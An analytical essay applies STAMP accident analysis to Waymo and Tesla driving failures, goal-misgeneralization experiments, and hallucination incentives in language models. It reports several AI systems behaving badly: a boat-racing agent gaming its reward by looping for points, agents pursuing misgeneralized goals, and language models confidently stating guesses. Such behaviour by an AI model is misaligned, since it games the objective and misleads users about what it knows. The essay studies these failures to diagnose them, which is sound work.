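American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. Starting in September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove past them. Waymo's explanation is unusually informative because the company attributes the failure to a change in one part of the software and describes a repair to another.

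Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that after this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The repair stopped the software from putting this goal ahead of staying stopped for the bus.

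The violations began with a change to the process model, and Waymo tried to end them by changing the control algorithm. Restoring the old prediction method might also have worked, since Waymo reports that the behaviour had not appeared before the August release. The danger came from the combination of the two parts, as with MuZero's learned model and its search.

The priority rule is still arguably the more basic flaw. A bus with its stop arm out is loading children, not trying to leave, so the belief that the car was holding it up was probably false. But even if it had been true, the car should have stayed where it was. The old predictions had only kept the software from applying a bad rule in these situations.

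That explanation doesn't cover every incident. NHTSA began its investigation because of a video from Atlanta. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) describes how on 22 September a car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus and drove around its front, close to children who were getting off. According to EVMagz, Waymo said that the bus partly blocked the car's path and that the car's sensors couldn't detect the lights or stop sign.

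If that is right, the input was inadequate and Atlanta was a Class 2 scenario. But the car also passed the arm that swings out from the front of the bus to keep children away from the bus. Whether the arm and the children were enough to identify a loading school bus depends on how much a competent system should infer from them.

### What the remote worker told the car

The clearest record of a belief comes from Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, after Waymo had installed its repair. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was flashing its red lights. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

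An analyst can read part of the car's process model from the question and answer, without a probe. The car received a false answer about the bus, and passing would have been reasonable if the answer had been true, so the analyst can trace the immediate error to the feedback. The worker was also a controller with a process model, and the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain what the worker could see or why the answer was wrong.

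Waymo's control algorithm may also have had a flaw. If the car's cameras still registered the flashing lights after the worker answered, the software let one mistaken person overrule good evidence. If they didn't, the car needed the worker's help and received bad information. The preliminary account doesn't include the car's own estimate, so the public record doesn't show which happened.

The inquiries were still open in December 2026. Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*), and the NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation (Audacy). The safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

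On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair. NHTSA still has to determine what caused these later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA has kept the total number confidential. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March.

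The later incidents don't prove that Waymo misdiagnosed the original problem. A car might pass a bus because it doesn't detect the lights, because a remote worker gives it wrong information, or because its software prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped. Waymo's change of priorities addresses only the last cause. The same update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so even a sharp fall in violations wouldn't have shown that the change of priorities was responsible.

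NHTSA has asked Waymo for evidence that could separate these causes. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requested video of each incident alongside the car's planned paths and the predicted paths of other road users. Where this didn't fully explain the car's behaviour, Waymo was to add views of perception, planning or anything else that influenced the decision. NHTSA also asked how the car or a remote worker decides whether the car may pass a stopped bus. With complete answers, investigators could probably classify many of the incidents individually by cause.

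### How much a recall report reveals

Other recall reports differ widely in how clearly they separate flaws in the process model from flaws in the control algorithm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, from an earlier Cruise case, says the software could wrongly predict how articulated vehicles, which bend in the middle, would move. This is a process-model flaw, described in almost the words a STAMP analyst would use.

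A Waymo recall in May 2026 suggests a flaw in the control algorithm instead. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. The cars detected at least a possible hazard, but their response was too weak. A car that underestimated the water's depth would behave the same way, though, so "control algorithm" is only the more likely classification.

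In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, Waymo attributes collisions with gates and chains to how its software detected the object "or" how it responded. Some collisions may have had one cause and some the other, but that wording doesn't show what share had each.

For a 2026 recall over cars that drove into closed construction zones on freeways, NHTSA describes a planned update that will both detect the zones and avoid entering them. Such a broad repair makes sense for safety, but, as with Senczyszyn and colleagues' retraining of their drone, its success won't show which part had failed.

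The law requires companies to write these reports, but they choose how much of the mechanism to describe, so a company may know the exact cause and leave it out.

### Tesla's end-to-end system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. In the release notes for version 12, Tesla described its city driving software as a single end-to-end neural network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. If that description is accurate, engineers can't assume that the network passes a label such as "red light" to a separate planner.

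NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after 58 reports of traffic violations. Many concerned cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes some cars entering a junction on red after stopping completely.

A full stop suggests that FSD detected something to stop for, though it may have been only the car in front. Either of two flaws could then have produced the same path. FSD may have mistaken another lane's green light for its own, which would be a process-model flaw, or it may have treated the red light like a stop sign and moved off when the junction looked clear, which would be a control-algorithm flaw.

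Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. This hints at a fault in the process model, caused by something about the location such as confusing signals or wrong map data. NHTSA understood that Tesla had taken action there but did not specify what Tesla changed. A correction to the map would have supported the process-model explanation, but an instruction to wait longer at the intersection would have been consistent with a fault in either the process model or the control algorithm.

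The car's screen provides another clue, because it shows the driver the traffic-light state that FSD has detected. Some complaints described a failure to detect and display the right state. In a modular car, where the planner and the screen receive the same signal, a wrong display would be strong evidence of an error in the process model. An end-to-end system might produce the display through a separate output that has no effect on the driving. If so, a screen that correctly showed red while the car drove on wouldn't prove that the decision was at fault, and a probe's reading has the same limitation.

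NHTSA nonetheless assumes in its questions that Tesla can separate detection from response. For each crash, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to report how FSD perceived and classified the signals, whether it did so accurately, and whether the result conflicted with map data. NHTSA asks separately what driving response FSD had planned. The item on perception corresponds closely to STAMP's process model, and the item on the planned response to the output of the control algorithm.

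Tesla could answer the first item for an end-to-end network if it had also trained the network to report the state of traffic lights, or if it fitted a probe afterwards. It would then need to show that the driving decision depended on the reported state. NHTSA asked whether the perception was accurate but didn't request an experiment that changes it. In its letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain how the system works, including how it perceives, classifies and responds to signals. A good answer would at least establish whether the display and the driving use the same estimate.

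The public can't tell how fully Tesla answered NHTSA. Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026, and NHTSA extended part of the deadline to 23 February. EVMagz describes Tesla's submissions to the agency as heavily redacted. NHTSA may know more than it has released, but its published documents show what the cars did but not whether they failed to detect the signals or detected them and responded badly.

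Another NHTSA investigation is about FSD in poor visibility, where the input may be the problem. The agency's opening letter, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), treats "detecting and responding appropriately" as one ability. By July 2026, investigators were also asking for an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which bears on the company's decision to remove radar from its cars, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

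Missing sensor input is easier to identify from outside the network than a fault in the network's processing. If glare hid a pedestrian from every camera, the network lacked information that radar might have supplied. If she was plainly visible in the recorded images, investigators can rule out a missing input, but they still have to find out whether the network failed to recognise her or failed to brake for her.

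More recent cases reveal even less. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) records a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, supported by three video links. A car that speeds through a school zone may have missed the sign, or registered it and kept up with traffic, and a video of the car's speed doesn't show which. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's report confirms that driver assistance was on, but the published version is redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports the same problem in three other cases. Knowing that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash, let alone which of its parts failed.

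### The signals that designers record

The evidence available to investigators depends heavily on choices engineers made before the accident. Uber's software had to produce labels and predicted paths because its planner used them, so the NTSB could examine them in sequence. Cruise's software had a category for the type of impact, and Waymo's had an estimate of whether the car was holding up a bus. Because engineers had already defined these variables, none of the companies had to search for hidden ones after the event.

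If a modular planner receives no signal for "a person may be under the car", it can't take that possibility into account, and investigators have found a gap in the process model. But an end-to-end network may represent the possibility in its activations even if its log has no such entry, because the log includes only the information that someone chose to read out.

Even a complete modular log can show that a label was wrong without showing why the perception network produced it, and that network may itself mix estimates and decisions. For example, a detector might report fewer pedestrians in uncertain cases because its developers penalised false alarms heavily in training. The planner would then receive a wrong estimate that partly reflected the developers' priorities.

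A car driven by an end-to-end network could preserve better evidence if it recorded its full sensor input, the exact version of the network and the contents of any memory. Its maker could then recompute the activations from just before the accident, replace the red light in the recorded input with a clearer one, and see whether the car would have stopped. NHTSA already asks Tesla for software versions, vehicle logs and video, but compressed video may lack details that the network received. Investigators would also need access to the network to repeat the test independently.

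## Whether "flawed design" applies to logic that nobody wrote

A trained controller can have a flawed design in STAMP's sense, because Leveson judges a control algorithm by whether it enforces the safety constraints, not by who wrote it. But calling the design flawed doesn't identify what to repair, so an engineer has to look at the choices people made when they trained and tested the network. STAMP's finer distinction between a bad specification and a bad implementation applies only if somebody has written down what the network is supposed to do.

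### What the handbook takes for granted

Leveson and Thomas give three general reasons why a control algorithm may be flawed: it was specified wrongly, it was implemented wrongly, or it became inadequate over time. In the English chemical reactor, the programmers followed their instructions, so the specification was at fault. If they had been told to open the water valve first but had coded the valves in the wrong order, the implementation would have been at fault, and comparing the code with the specification could have revealed the mistake.

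Senczyszyn and colleagues specified a reward for their drone, and training produced the control algorithm, so the algorithm itself was never specified. Leveson's 2004 classification fits this case more easily, because it refers only to a control algorithm whose design doesn't enforce the constraints and to flaws in the "creation process", which includes training.

### Dropping the category

One response is that "flawed design" no longer applies. *Safe AI* (2022) describes how adaptive systems can behave unsafely in ways nobody necessarily specified, intended or consciously implemented. We call a design decision flawed by comparing it with the decision somebody should have made, but nobody decided how sharply the drone should turn in a crosswind.

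This argument would also exempt a lot of ordinary software. Leveson points out that engineers often write programs whose behaviour they can't determine under all conditions. Nobody decided, for example, that the Mars Polar Lander should cut its engines 40 metres up. STAMP has also always covered human controllers, whose decision logic nobody wrote.

Leveson applies "design" even to parts that have no logic. The space shuttle Challenger was lost after an O-ring, a seal in a rocket joint, let hot gas escape. Leveson writes that the design did not effectively impose the required constraint on the gas.

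Dropping the category would also leave some accidents unclassified. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a controller might act unsafely: a physical failure, an inadequate control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, or an inadequate process model. Without "inadequate control algorithm", none of the remaining reasons would fit a network that receives accurate information, correctly infers the state of the process from it and still does something dangerous.

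The argument does show that unsafe behaviour is poor evidence of what a network's developers wanted.

### Blaming the choices people made

Another response is to look for the flaw in what people did choose: the objective, the data, the architecture, the tests and the decision to release. STAMP already covers these choices. Leveson draws one control structure for a system's operation and another for its development. The development structure runs from legislators and regulators through company and project managers to the engineers who design and test the system.

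For Challenger, she asks why the design failed to impose the constraint, why people chose it, why they didn't find the flaw during development, and whether another design might have worked better. An investigator could ask the same questions about a neural network without knowing what any of its weights do.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a case where this works well. Amazon trained a tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars, using the résumés of people the company had hired before. The tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Nobody wrote a rule against women, but Amazon's choice of past hiring decisions as the standard for a good candidate explains the behaviour.

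The explanation is weaker when the same choices can produce different networks. *Goal Misgeneralization* considers two settings of a network's weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that both do well in training but behave differently in new situations. Which one training produces depends partly on the network's random initial weights. Suppose a team trains two drones with the same code, data and reward, and only one of them hits trees in the wind. The team's choices can explain why it risked producing a bad drone and why its tests didn't catch it, but not why the two drones differ.

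It is also too easy to find a human choice behind every failure, because somebody could always have tested more. Leveson criticises older accident models because investigators have to decide arbitrarily where to stop tracing events backwards. An investigator of a trained network has the same problem, since she could blame the reward, the test plan, the budget or the release date. Attributing an accident to a human choice is useful only if she names the choice and an available alternative that would probably have prevented the accident.

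### Judging the logic by what it enforces

The remaining response is to apply the category unchanged. Leveson writes that control software contributes to an accident when it doesn't enforce the appropriate constraints, or when it commands behaviour that violates them. Neither test requires that a person wrote the logic. Senczyszyn and colleagues' drone sometimes broke its 0.25-metre limit even in still air. By these tests, the controller's design was flawed if nothing was wrong with the drone's sensors or motors.

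Showing that the control algorithm was flawed usually takes much more evidence than showing that the controller as a whole was badly designed. A brake unit with a dead touchdown switch also violates its constraints, but nobody would blame its rule for braking. The analyst therefore has to judge the algorithm given how the controller represented the situation, which she often can't find out for a network.

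Someone also has to state the constraints. *Safe AI* notes that AI trained on data has been particularly successful at tasks such as translation, for which people struggle to write a concise specification. But a safety constraint such as "stay 0.25 metres from trees" can be much simpler than a full description of good flying.

The lack of an author matters more when engineers try to show that a network is safe. One violation is enough to establish a flaw, but successful tests don't establish that there are none. If a controller fails independently in each test with probability $f$, its chance of passing $n$ tests in a row is

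$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-fn}$$

Engineers need about three million tests without a failure, in conditions that match real use, to be 95% confident that $f$ is below one in a million. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of how the system works inside, as well as testing. Engineers can read the design of hand-written software, but for an end-to-end network they would need something like the probes and interventions that have so far worked best on small game-playing agents.

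The third response is therefore right about what counts as a flaw, while the second is more useful for deciding what to change.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

In 2018, Ortega and Maini of DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, proposed a distinction that helps to sort these flaws. Rudner and Toner illustrate it with a robot that has to move a mug:

- The ideal specification is what the designer wants: the robot moves the mug in reasonable time without breaking it or anything else.
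- The design specification is what the designer actually builds in, such as a formula that penalises the robot for being slow, getting too close to other objects or putting the mug in the wrong place.
- The revealed specification is what the robot does in use.

If the design specification differs from the ideal, the developers chose a bad objective, which is close to the handbook's flawed specification. If the robot's behaviour differs from the design specification, the robot failed to learn the objective properly, whether or not the objective was good. This is close to a flawed implementation.

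In a boat-racing video game that Rudner and Toner describe, an AI player learned to loop endlessly in a harbour and repeatedly set its boat on fire, because this earned the most points. The objective was bad because it rewarded points rather than finishing the race.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot in the same environment did this correctly, so the agent could learn the order by following it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and lost more and more reward, although it could observe each penalty. It had learned to follow its partner, even though the objective was sound.

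An analyst can often tell these cases apart without looking inside the network. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the written objective $R$, measured in the conditions where the failure happened. She compares the observed behaviour with an acceptable alternative:

$$J_R(\pi_{\text{observed}}) > J_R(\pi_{\text{acceptable}})$$

If the bad behaviour earns more reward than acceptable behaviour would, as it does for the boat, the objective needs to change. If acceptable behaviour would have earned more, as it would for the agent among the spheres, the network learned the objective badly. A controller can have both flaws, so changing the objective may not be enough.

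*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that investigators should trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these, rather than automatically blame the objective. It adds that an objective isn't dangerous just because it leaves something out. For example, a reward for moving mugs that leaves out the curtains is harmless if no good way of moving mugs damages the curtains.

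The match with the handbook's categories is loose, because researchers disagree about how much belongs to the specification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) includes the training environment, the reward and the training algorithm. Rudner and Toner concentrate on the objective and leave out the rest of the process.

The diagnosis for the CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin because it had always been at the end of the level in training, depends on what counts as the specification. If the specification is only the reward, it was correct and the agents learned it badly. If it includes the levels, the researchers specified the task badly by always putting the coin in the same place. Either way, the fix is to vary the coin's position in training. Barrett and colleagues avoid the question by placing both badly specified and badly learned goals under the human supervisor's process model.

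### Failure in conditions absent from training

Neural networks often fail in situations that their training didn't include. In STAMP's terms, the network may have been an inadequate controller when it was created, or the process may have changed afterwards, as when doctors began to implant pacemakers in children.

Another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* shows why the choice is difficult. An agent collects apples, each worth one point, and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which are worth no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent in 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present, and tested it in 200-step games. After the agent destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and collected fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step games didn't have this problem.

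If the developers always intended the agent to play for 200 steps, the flaw was there from the start, because they trained it on the wrong games. If they built it for 25-step games and somebody else later ran it for longer, the process changed, as it did for the pacemaker. The agent's weights and behaviour are identical in both cases. The correct classification depends on what the developers intended, which an investigator will find in their documents.

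Leveson says manufacturers must tell customers which assumptions about the operating environment the safety analysis relied on. This is harder for a trained network because its data may contain assumptions that nobody noticed. For example, the developers of the 25-step agent might never have thought to list the assumption that there will always be monsters.

Sometimes the controller changes the process. In a third experiment, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. The agent learns continuously, with no separate testing stage. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement earned more reward. As it became competent, it usually cut down all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct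 and couldn't recover.

The process changed only because the agent succeeded at what its training encouraged. I would call this a flaw in creation, since the designers could have predicted that a good woodcutter would reduce the number of trees. "Later change" fits better when something outside the system causes the change and the developers had no good reason to expect it.

### Who designed the guessing

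Language models sometimes guess when they don't know a fact, and state the guess as confidently as if they knew it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this to how developers score their models. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with probability $p$ of answering correctly earns $p$ on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

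Now suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A guess is worth making only if

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75. At $p = 0.6$, a guess would lose 0.6 points on average, so the model should decline.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

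Besides scoring, the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, also causes errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that this happens even if the text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training can reduce these errors, but accuracy scores discourage developers from using methods that make models decline to answer more often.

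A follow-up experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a penalty of 1.

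| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 percentage points of wrong answers along with 7 points of right ones. Most people would probably accept that trade for medical questions. But a developer who compared the two versions on accuracy alone would reject the check for all four models.

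Nobody wrote a rule to guess when unsure, but people made choices that favoured guessing. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. Benchmark writers share some responsibility, though not always much. Those who wrote the question set in this experiment didn't intend accuracy to be its headline measure, but others treated it as one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also cautions that evaluations encourage guessing through the way they measure performance, but don't directly cause the false answers.

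In terms of the three specifications, this is largely a badly chosen objective. OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. But no answer and a wrong answer get the same accuracy score, so the design specification differs from the ideal one.

The models' behaviour also differed from the design. The researchers told the four models how answers would be scored. The models declined more often as the stakes rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

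This could be a flaw in either the process model or the control algorithm. A model that follows the scoring rule should guess when $\hat p > L/(1+L)$, where $\hat p$ is its estimate of its chance of being right. If it guesses too often, $\hat p$ may be too high, which would be an error in its process model of its own knowledge. Or $\hat p$ may be accurate and the model may not apply the threshold, which would be an error in the control algorithm. Kalai and colleagues call the models overconfident, which suggests the first, but the scores alone are consistent with both. The default to decline in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which familiar names can switch off, is ambiguous in much the same way.

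*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) offers a way to separate the two by design. Its method trains a model to give an answer together with a stated confidence $q$, and adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the usual reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the model's true chance of being right is $p$, its expected reward is highest when it states $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ is never negative, the model isn't penalized on average for guessing, but exaggerating its confidence lowers its expected reward. The paper reports that this reward improved both accuracy and the match between stated confidence and results, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards often make models worse at judging their confidence.

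An engineer can then write the decision rule herself, for example by showing users only answers whose stated confidence $q$ is above 0.75. This restores something like STAMP's division, with a learned belief and a written rule. If users still see too many wrong answers, she can check whether the stated confidence was too high or her threshold was too low.

Recent results show that developers can change how often their models guess. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give a correct one. In September, it reported that this rate fell from 92% to 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. It later measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models.

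Such large differences between leading models make it hard to argue that training inevitably produces guessing. We can't tell from them whether the more cautious models estimate their own knowledge better or apply a stricter threshold for answering. A low rate also isn't enough to make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's September list, at 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declines almost everything it can't answer.

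### Standards for cars

Standards bodies have mostly defined flaws in a way that doesn't depend on an author. ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of a car's intended functions, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It calls their source a "functional insufficiency", which can be either an insufficiency of specification, where the specification is incomplete or otherwise inadequate, or a performance insufficiency, where the system's technical capability is too limited. Either kind leads to hazardous behaviour when a "triggering condition" activates it.

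Suppose an automatic brake fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. If the developers never required it to work in low sun, the specification was insufficient. If they did require it, the network's performance was insufficient. These two categories correspond roughly to a badly chosen objective and a badly learned one, and an engineer can apply them to a network without claiming that anyone wrote its logic.

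The concept of a triggering condition also makes it less important whether a flaw dates from the network's creation or from a later change. The weakness is in the network from the start, and low sun activates it. But this can hide a useful distinction, because a developer who ignored low sun deserves more criticism than one whose cars encountered something new.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, builds on this approach. Developers who follow it give data its own safety requirements and life cycle, and argue from evidence that the AI system is safe enough. In STAMP's terms, much of this concerns the control structure for development. If a data set contains no pictures of pedestrians in low sun, an assessor can record that as a flaw without knowing how the network recognises people.

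Researchers use "design" in a similar way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides research on building trustworthy AI systems into specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that it does. "Designing" here includes training methods and precise edits to a finished model. An engineer can therefore design a network in this sense without writing its decision logic.

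### Written rules for a model's behaviour

Some AI companies publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Investigators can compare a model's behaviour with such a document, much as they would compare a human operator's actions with an operating procedure. If the Model Spec prohibits something and the model does it, the handbook's "flawed implementation" applies fairly naturally. If the model follows the document and somebody gets hurt, the specification was flawed.

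This works only if the document is definite enough. OpenAI's ranking, which puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, is not. Give a correct answer a value of 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. The ranking holds for any positive $L$, so the confidence above which the model should guess, $L/(1+L)$, could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A model may be following the ranking whether it guesses when it is 10% sure or declines when it is 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague and propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, but they concede that users rarely state one. In ordinary use, the model therefore has to judge how much a mistake would matter.

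In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Broad values apply to situations that no rule anticipated, but they make it harder to show that a model departed from the document. Two reasonable people could disagree about whether an answer was honest enough, and therefore about whether the specification or the implementation was flawed.

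### Defective products

Under product liability law, people harmed by a defective product may be able to recover damages without proving that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is very close to judging a controller by whether it enforces the constraints. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer therefore can't escape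 liability just by showing that nobody wrote the harmful logic.

The directive also lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove one and she shows that one is likely. This presumption can settle who pays for a crash, but it doesn't help a STAMP analyst find out whether the network failed to detect a pedestrian or detected her but failed to brake.

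American law usually distinguishes two kinds of defect that resemble the handbook's two flaws. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. A flaw in a trained network can resemble both. The network's behaviour may depart from what the developers intended, as with a manufacturing defect, but every copy has the same flaw because it has the same weights, as with a design defect.

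Plaintiffs suing over chatbots have focused on design. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, also alleging a design defect.

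People decide whether to include age checks, so the Florida ruling fits the approach of blaming human choices. It doesn't settle whether the learned logic that produced a particular reply can itself be a defective design.

Leveson was wary of leaving safety to the courts. In 2004, she wrote that people tend to turn to them when no regulator has authority, and warned that fear of lawsuits could needlessly stifle innovation. Her theory also has a different purpose from a court's. She wants investigators to explain accidents well enough to prevent the next one, not stop once they have found somebody to blame.

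In many American states, though, a claimant who alleges a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and an engineer needs to know the same thing. The alternative can leave the network unchanged. For a model that guesses too much, it could be the check that Kalai and colleagues tested, which cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two-thirds.
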